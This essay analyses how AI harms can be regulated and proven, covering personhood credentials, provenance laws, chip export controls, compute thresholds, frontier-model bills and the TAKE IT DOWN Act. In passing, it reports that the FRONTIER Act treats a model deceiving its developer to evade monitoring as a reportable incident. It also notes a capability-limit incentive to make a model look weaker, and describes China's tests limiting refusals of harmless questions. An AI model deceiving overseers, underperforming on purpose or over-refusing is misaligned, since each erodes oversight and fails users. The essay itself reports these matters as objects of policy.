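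A person enrols by applying to an issuer, which could be a government or a private body. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The check depends on something offline, such as a visit or a passport, because AI systems cannot appear in person.

The holder keeps the credential on a device. When a forum asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The forum learns that the holder has a valid credential and, if the holder agrees, that the credential is new to the forum. It knows the holder only by a pseudonym specific to that forum. The issuer and other sites can't connect the pseudonym to the holder's activity elsewhere, even if they pool their records. But if the forum bans the holder, it can refuse the same credential next time.

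Under the proposal, each issuer would give a person at most one credential, but there would be several issuers. If a forum accepted credentials from four of them, a troll could open four accounts, whereas today he might open thousands. A single issuer would limit fake accounts more tightly, but it would have far too much power over who can take part online.

Adler and colleagues also suggest using credentials for AI agents. An agent could prove that a real person vouches for it, and a service could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents if the agent caused harm.

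The largest deployment is World ID, from a company formerly called Worldcoin that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, only about 1.1 million of them in North America. Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the US, Zoom planned to use World ID against impersonation on video calls, and Docusign was testing it for signatures. In October the company offered its tools to banks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

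World ID offers three levels of proof: an iris scan at a device called an orb, a government identity document, or a selfie. Each service chooses the level it requires, so "verified human" can mean different things on different websites. A selfie seems a poor basis for a personhood credential, since Adler and colleagues had already warned that AI can fake selfie checks.

### Laws on cameras and accounts

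California has gone furthest on cameras. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users include a hidden record in what they capture, for devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. The record must give the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and the device must embed it by default, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

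According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026), Utah has a similar duty starting on the same day, with the same daily civil penalty, and the US has no federal provenance standard. A bill by Senator Maria Cantwell would create one. Neither Article 50 of the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling measures place a duty on camera makers.

An enforcer can check the Californian duty by buying a phone, taking a photograph and reading the file. The rule is less certain to help viewers. A signature is not among the items the record must contain, and Young and colleagues worry that platforms will display ordinary metadata that anyone can edit. A manufacturer might then comply fully even though forgers could write a false date into the record.

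Rules on verified accounts vary much more. A 2024 EU regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet. Using the wallet is voluntary, but the largest platforms must accept it from users who want to log in with it. People may use pseudonyms where no law requires their legal identity. The regulation does not require platforms to check that their users are human.

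Since 2017, Chinese law has required platforms to collect the real identities of people who post or send messages. In July 2025 the government added a voluntary national network ID, which lets people register without giving their names to the platform. The state still knows who they are, whereas Adler and colleagues want to hide users' activity from the issuer too.

No general US federal law requires social media companies to verify their users. But both the US and the EU require online marketplaces to verify certain sellers, mainly because of counterfeit, stolen and unsafe goods. Those rules work the same way whether or not the seller used AI.

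### Objections and replies

Most genuine photographs carry no signature and won't for years, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA record as "silent when absent". Young and colleagues nevertheless expect audiences to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signatures spread, which could discredit someone who films an atrocity on an old phone. They suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and teaching people what the signals mean. That may not be enough, because people can still notice when a badge is missing.

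It seems better to require proof that material is genuine only where the recipient can ask for it in advance and the other side has a practical way to supply it. An insurer can tell customers to photograph damage with a signing app, but a newspaper that receives footage from a war has no control over whether the witness's phone could sign it.

Credentials raise a similar problem of access. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They reply that services can make credentials optional, and that issuers could reach people whom existing systems exclude. They add that without credentials, services may start to distrust all strangers, which would hurt some of the same people. But credentials may not stay optional. They also argue that once trustworthy people verify their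 AI agents, everyone will suspect unverified agents, and the same reasoning would apply to people without credentials.

Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for its own use. To limit these risks, Adler and colleagues propose competing issuers, outside audits, open-source software and strict limits on stored data. Competition helps only if services accept more than one issuer, and a popular platform might well choose a single partner. Photography has a similar problem, since whoever maintains the list of trusted signers decides which cameras' signatures are accepted.

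The threat to anonymity depends heavily on the design. Cryptography can prevent a credential from linking a person's accounts, but it does not stop ordinary browser tracking, and people who fear exposure may keep quiet even if the system is sound. Photographers in dangerous places risk more. Apple criticises C2PA because it could tie a picture to a specific device or person, while InfoQ reports objections from developers that the anonymity Apple promises depends on Apple's own cloud.

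Finally, a verified person can still post AI text, as Adler and colleagues accept. Someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and use it to deceive matches, and the service would have to detect this from other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours. Adler and colleagues reply that one such profile does far less harm than hundreds. A personhood credential therefore limits how many accounts a deceiver can run, but it does not help a regulator prove that a particular post came from an AI system.

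Even that limit could weaken if people sold their verification. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential open many accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. They propose capping the number of accounts per credential and making holders verify themselves again at regular intervals, which would also inconvenience people who don't sell their verification.

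## The case for controlling chips, developers and licences

Signatures on photographs and credentials for accounts work only if millions of people adopt them. Supporters of upstream control would rather regulate the few dozen companies that design and make AI chips, run the largest data centres or train the most capable models. These companies own buildings, keep accounts and employ people who can testify. An inspector can count chips, read records or test a model to find out whether a company broke a rule, without having to identify who made a particular video.

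### Why computing power is easier to police

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the original argument that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other two things developers need to build an AI system. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and governments have a poor record of stopping them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one company is using it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user.

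Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make computing power a good target for regulators. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that consume a lot of electricity. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Owners can exclude people from using their chips, and officials can count the chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies supply the chips. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when the paper appeared.

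The supply chain is also slow to change. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer cut off by regulators cannot quickly find another source. Sastry and colleagues rate finished AI models as much harder to detect and quantify than chips, since a model is a file that people can copy or steal. AI is therefore easiest to control before training ends.

Supporters of these controls also expect governments to regulate the use of AI, but argue that rules on use can't prevent the worst harms alone. One reason is that running a copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, especially if criminals or a hostile state have stolen the model. Another is that a model can do damage far beyond the place where someone uses it. If it designs a new pathogen, the design can spread even if only one laboratory ever ran the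 model. Some of these dangers could arise inside the developer's own offices, before the public sees any output.

This is a narrow argument about catastrophes. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone and to use such controls only against risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They disagree among themselves about which specific measures are desirable. The argument does not cover the fake video of a company director, because a fraudster can make one with a tiny fraction of the computing power at which any of these rules would apply.

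### How export controls work

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Officials decide which chips the rule covers by calculating a score, which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The 2023 version of the rules covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, scored about 2,400. A second test compares the score with the chip's area, to stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many small chips.

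A prosecutor has to prove that the chip was over the limit, that it went to a destination or buyer the rules cover, and that the exporter had no licence. A datasheet proves that the chip was over the limit, and the department's files prove that the exporter had no licence. Export declarations, invoices and serial numbers usually show where the exporter sent the chip, but they may not show who ended up using it. A criminal case also requires proof that the exporter broke the rules wilfully.

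*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to that customer. If the world's largest AI chip company can face such questions about one buyer, paperwork at the point of sale is not enough to establish who ends up with the chips.

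The US government has also changed its chip export rules repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped it days before companies had to comply. The government required a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of the much faster H200 to China case by case. These changes make it harder to find out whether the controls work, because no version has lasted long enough for its effects to show clearly. They don't make breaches harder to prove, since lawyers only need the rule that applied on the day.

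### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would let an exporter or an official check a chip's location after the sale. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from a server in Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

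A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is roughly where its owner claims, provided nobody has extracted the key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is elsewhere, since a congested network also causes delay. If the owner unplugs the chip, it sends no reply. An enforcer who gets slow replies or none has a reason to visit the data centre, but no proof of smuggling.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. Later that year, Nvidia announced that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Honest data centres can use it to show where their chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

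### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. US export law has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export, so a company in a restricted country could use chips in a data centre elsewhere. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to close this gap.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out what governments could ask of cloud companies, or "compute providers". It compares these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers and watch for money laundering, and to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to carry them. A compute provider could protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell the government, and cut off those who break the rules.

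Providers already have much of the evidence, because they need billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate the total computation. To find out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which secure hardware certifies facts about a job without revealing its contents, will eventually make this unnecessary.

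If a law required providers to check customers' identities, an auditor could use customer files to establish whether a provider had made the checks. The provider's records could also be evidence against a customer. Suppose a developer tells the government that it has not trained any large models, but its provider billed it for running 50,000 chips continuously for three months. An investigator would have a strong case without seeing any of the developer's files.

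No general duty of this kind applies in the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the change as a shift in strategy from managing AI risks to winning a race with China. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill in the previous Congress, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models (the most capable ones), chips and cloud services, but it did not pass.

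Heim and colleagues identify two serious problems with their own proposal. Some of the most advanced developers are cloud companies or have close partnerships with one, so a cloud company could end up reporting on itself or a close partner. They would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, but a company has less reason to be candid about itself than about a customer. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, so they think the scheme needs international adoption.

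### Counting a training run

Several laws decide which developers owe extra duties by how much computation they use to train a model. This differs from controlling chips because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, legislators can use training computation to pick out the models a rule covers even if nobody regulates the hardware.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published the relevant numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

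6 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26, so the model is at almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of California's.

An investigator who didn't trust Meta's token count could start from the hardware. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time, which at the chip's peak speed makes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the Californian threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and the total based on the token count implies that these ran at about 35% of peak. A cloud company's bill alone would therefore give only an upper limit, leaving it unclear whether the model fell under California's law. To settle that, the investigator would need measurements of how busy the chips were, or the developer's own training records.

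Most cases near the frontier are probably less delicate, partly because the training runs are so large. At the same efficiency, a developer using H100s would need about 80 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. That is 100,000 chips running for about 33 days, drawing about 140 megawatts and costing roughly $160 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Newer chips need fewer hours, but a developer would not reach this scale by accident, and it would be very hard to do so without suppliers, landlords and an electricity company noticing.

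The count also has to include work after the first training run. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July 2026, adds the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. A developer that started with a model of Llama's size and spent another 6.2 × 10^25 operations improving it would reach the 10^26 threshold months after release. The bill lets the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

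### What developers must document, report and open to inspection

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These developers must keep technical documentation, including a record of the computing power they used, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

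The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing use in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of two to 15 days for incident reports, depending on the harm.

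The AI Office has considerable power to check these claims. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, with access that may extend to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to the same maximum as a large company that breaches Article 50. A developer can also be fined for refusing access, so it gains little by hiding the evidence.

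American states rely much more on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally.

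New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. She thought the draft placed broad obligations on developers without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. The amendments also steeply cut the maximum fines, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million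 for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | EU, models above 10^25 operations | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes; AI Office enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Document | Technical file, tests and risk assessment | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and disclosure filings |
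| Report | Serious incidents | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Safety incidents |
| Official scrutiny | AI Office can demand files and evaluate the model | No routine right to inspect | State financial regulator can write rules and enforce them |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

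Anyone can check whether a Californian developer has published a framework on its website, but proving that the developer ignored it takes internal test results, emails and witnesses. The state has no inspectors who routinely look for these. SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident later reveals that a developer didn't run tests it claimed to have run, the published framework becomes evidence against it.

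AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That seems reasonable, since safety tests written into law in 2024 would have suited the models of 2026 badly, while a duty to publish and follow a safety plan still applies when the plan is updated. The drawback is that the developer largely writes the standard by which the state will judge it, and a vague plan is hard to violate.

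Illinois has tried to strengthen the evidence by requiring independent third parties to audit developers. This is the main distinguishing feature of its law, SB 315, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. An audit gives the state an outsider's written account of what happened inside the company. Its usefulness depends on who pays the auditors and whether they can talk to staff and see unedited test results.

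### China's filing system

Licences simplify proof further, because the developer has to satisfy officials before it acts. China has the best-established example. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing, but it works like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch without it.

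The company carries out much of the assessment itself, following a standard that sets numerical thresholds. Its staff check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable. The company also builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on the risks listed in the standard, which include subverting the state, discrimination and infringing privacy. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must pass. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The second limit discourages developers from passing by refusing everything. Regulators can then repeat the tests on the service.

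By the end of 2025, 748 AI services had completed China's national filing, up from 302 a year earlier. Another 435 apps and features that build on a filed model had registered locally. Providers must display the model's name and filing number, so an inspector can look for the number in the app and check it against the public list. An app without a number is in breach whatever it generates. Few rules are easier to enforce, which partly explains how the authorities can remove thousands of AI products in a single campaign.

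The aims of China's system differ sharply from those of American and European rules on frontier models. Most of its tests concern what a chatbot tells the public, including about politics, and a company that uses a dangerous model only internally has no public service to file. The system shows that a government can run advance approval for hundreds of services, but not that the same method would catch a model capable of designing a weapon. The numbers also don't show how many services officials turned away.

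### Approval without a statute in the United States

The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a law. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four House members from both parties asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

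At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited for clearance, which came in early July, before opening it to everyone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this episode as formalising government approval for frontier model releases. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

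When a review is voluntary, nobody has to prove a breach, because a developer that refuses breaks no rule. Companies seem to cooperate because the government has other ways to penalise those that refuse, as the June export controls suggest. This approach works quickly, but outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. Five Democratic senators complained about this in August, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

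### Three proposals in Congress

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that vetting AI models should be mandatory, since the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The analogy with medicines is helpful but imperfect, because a drug company can run trials that measure a defined effect in patients, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, and its users may discover abilities that the tests missed.

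By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it but had enacted none. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a three-year restriction on state legislation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

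Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since released a revised version without him as a formal sponsor. The July text would license those who check AI models rather than the models themselves. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would publish safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also submit to checks by a federally licensed "independent verification organization". A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately safe, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a remedy that the developer did not carry out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to put unfavourable findings in writing, and those reports would be valuable evidence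 against the developer.

For most breaches, the regulator would need to prove that a document was missing, a report was late or a developer had departed from the published framework. The July bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. One is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The regulator could therefore act on a warning sign in the logs before a disaster occurred.

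The bill's central test would be much harder to apply. A verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using events such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No instrument measures either the benefits or the risk, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

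The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing. A breach would be easy to prove, because the regulator would only have to show that the model is on sale and that its own register contains no approval for it. Deciding whether to approve a model is harder, and if officials decide wrongly, the law can fail even when it is fully enforced.

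Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November, and it is now a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three proposals with formal sponsors from both parties. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes a liability clause for harm that models do to third parties.

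Covering internal use is important because a developer can keep its most capable model off the market for months while its own staff rely on it. Regulators would not learn of this from a register or from customers. They would need to prove that the company used a model before the evaluators had tested it, and the evidence would be access logs, computing records and what the evaluators saw. Evaluators who work in the building every day are more likely to notice such use than officials who send an annual questionnaire, though they may also grow close to the people they are supposed to check.

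The draft's boldest provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities or inputs grow. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to enforce, because evaluators could count chip-hours much as in the Llama example. A limit on capabilities would need tests that both sides accept, and a company close to its limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

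Most of these powers would start only 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. But a new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and without standards its inspectors would have nothing to check a model against.

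## The case for rules that apply whether or not AI was used

Ordinary fraud law already covers the case of the accounts clerk and the fake video of the company director, and a prosecutor can apply that law without proving that AI made the video. Licences and chip controls would not have protected the clerk.

Technology-neutral rules forbid or require the same conduct whether or not anyone used AI. Supporters want the law to treat most AI harms this way. They would enforce existing laws that already forbid a harm and fill any gaps with rules about the harm.

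### The argument for ignoring the tool

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ball (2024) argues to US state legislators for rules that apply whether or not AI was used. He thinks laws that punish people for spreading deceptive content are easier to enforce than rules that require AI developers and platforms to prevent it. Courts can deal with a harm that has already happened, while preventive rules may depend on technology that doesn't work. His example is AB 3211, a 2024 California bill that would have required watermarks that were "difficult to remove" without defining the phrase. It would also have made large websites label content as synthetic or not. The bill failed, and Ball thinks mandates nobody can meet create only an illusion of safety.

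Ball doesn't think existing law is enough, though. Some states give people no legal control over the use of their identity, some protect only public figures, and many allow claims only over commercial misuse. Some don't cover voices. A man who clones his former partner's voice to humiliate her might escape liability in such a state. Ball would fill the gap by forbidding people to distribute a digital replica of someone else with malicious or deceptive intent. Making the replica and releasing the software used to make it would stay legal.

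Figures that Ball cites for a different purpose provide one of the better arguments for this approach. Sumsub, a company that detects online fraud, found that deepfakes accounted for 2.6% of the online fraud it recorded in 2023, up from 0.2% in 2022. A rule confined to deepfakes would not have covered more than 97% of those frauds. Deepfakes' share has probably grown since, but fraudsters can still deceive people in many other ways.

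Ball's own proposal is not completely neutral. A law on digital replicas does not cover a lookalike actor, so the prosecutor has to show that the recording is artificial, although not that AI made it. Ball would also require people to declare any synthetic content in documents they submit under penalty of perjury, and lying about it would be a violation. Courts and state agencies would run watermark detectors on these documents and treat the results only as a reason to investigate. An enforcer would then need to prove origin, but only for a small set of documents whose authors have identified themselves.

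### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The most important American law that applies whether or not AI was used is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them.

The criminal part treats real images and "digital forgeries" as separate offences with almost identical elements. For both, the offender must knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. If the person is an adult, the image must not show something they voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or a matter of public concern. The publication must also cause harm, or the offender must intend it to. For a real image, prosecutors must prove that the offender knew, or should have known, that the person could expect privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. For a forgery, they must prove instead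 that the person did not consent to its publication. If the person is a minor, the offender must have meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. For real and forged images alike, the maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

A forgery can come from AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", provided a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image. Prosecutors therefore never need to show that AI, rather than ordinary editing software, produced the picture. They do need to know whether the image is real, but the victim can usually answer that, for example by testifying that she never posed for a photograph. If the victim may have been filmed secretly and doesn't know, prosecutors could presumably charge both offences in the alternative.

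Oddly, the penalty for threats also depends on the image's origin. Someone who threatens to publish a real intimate image of an adult faces up to two years in prison, but only up to 18 months if the image is a forgery. The victim may not have seen the image and may not know whether it is real.

The removal duty ignores origin altogether. It works as follows.

1. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request. It must help the platform find the image, state a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual, and include contact details.
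2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
3. If the platform fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against it as it would against a company that broke a consumer protection rule.

The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not email or broadband providers. Congress gave platforms a year to set up the process, so the duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) says penalties can reach $53,088 per violation and suggests that platforms give each request a confirmation number and keep victims informed. The confirmation numbers would also be good evidence. To prove a breach, the FTC needs a valid request, the time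 the platform received it, and a record that the image was still online 48 hours later.

The Act does not let victims sue the publisher or the platform, so victims must rely on other laws to claim damages. A criminal court must order a convicted offender to pay restitution and to forfeit the material and any proceeds. The Act also protects a platform from claims over an image it removed in good faith, even if publishing the image turns out to have been lawful.

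### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began by writing to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It warned them that they appeared to have no process for removal requests and told them to comply immediately. Its chairman also asked platforms to consider storing digital fingerprints, or hashes, of removed images so that the same pictures can't be posted again, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. The agency doesn't seem to have announced a penalty against a platform by early December.

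Criminal enforcement has moved faster. In June the Justice Department seized websites that published forged nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). On 8 September a court in Ohio sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years in prison. Cole reports that he had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and that investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone (*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His images included both real and AI-generated ones.

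Strahler's sentence is weak evidence of what the Act adds, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the Act's own maximum is two or three years per offence. The police found him because women reported him. One woman and her mother had received 31 calls and texts from him in nine days. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to apply the new definition of a forgery.

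### Notice and removal in Europe and China

The EU and China also require platforms to respond to notices, but their rules cover much more than intimate images. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. Other laws determine what is illegal. By June 2027, for example, member states must make it a crime to share intimate images without consent, or to make and share manipulated ones, where this is likely to cause serious harm. China's Civil Code lets people whose rights a post infringes demand its removal. It also forbids using information technology to forge a person's likeness in a way that infringes their rights to it, whether or not the technology is AI.

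| | US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU, Digital Services Act | China, Civil Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate images published without consent | Any illegal content | Posts that infringe someone's rights |
| Deadline | 48 hours | Timely decision, no fixed limit | Timely action, no fixed limit |
| Uploader's right to object | None in the Act | Reasons, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body | Can submit a statement denying infringement |
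| False notices | No penalty in the Act | Platforms suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices | Sender is liable for the damage |
| Platform that fails to act | FTC civil penalties | Fines of up to 6% of turnover, and possible liability for the content | Shares liability for the additional harm |

The American 48-hour deadline makes a breach much easier to prove, since a regulator in Europe or China has to argue about whether a delay was reasonable. However, the European and Chinese rules give the person who posted the material a way to respond. Congress could have kept the deadline and added an appeal after removal.

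### Images of child abuse

American law on child abuse images is the longest-running test of whether a ban can survive when fakes look real. Since 1982 the Supreme Court has allowed governments to ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not legally obscene, because making them involves abuse. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones.

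Congress banned realistic computer-generated child pornography in 1996 partly because it worried about proof. If computer images became indistinguishable from photographs, prosecutors might be unable to show that a particular picture contained a real child, and people who possessed real images would go free. The Justice Department's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* made this argument to the Supreme Court, quoting a Senate report that predicted existing bans "would be rendered unenforceable". Today's debate about labelling AI images raises much the same worry.

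The government lost in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Supreme Court held that the ban covered material that was neither obscene nor a product of child abuse, including serious films in which adults play teenagers. The Court rejected the argument about proof because it would let the government ban lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech. It also doubted the argument's premise, reasoning that if fictional images were a perfect substitute, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children.

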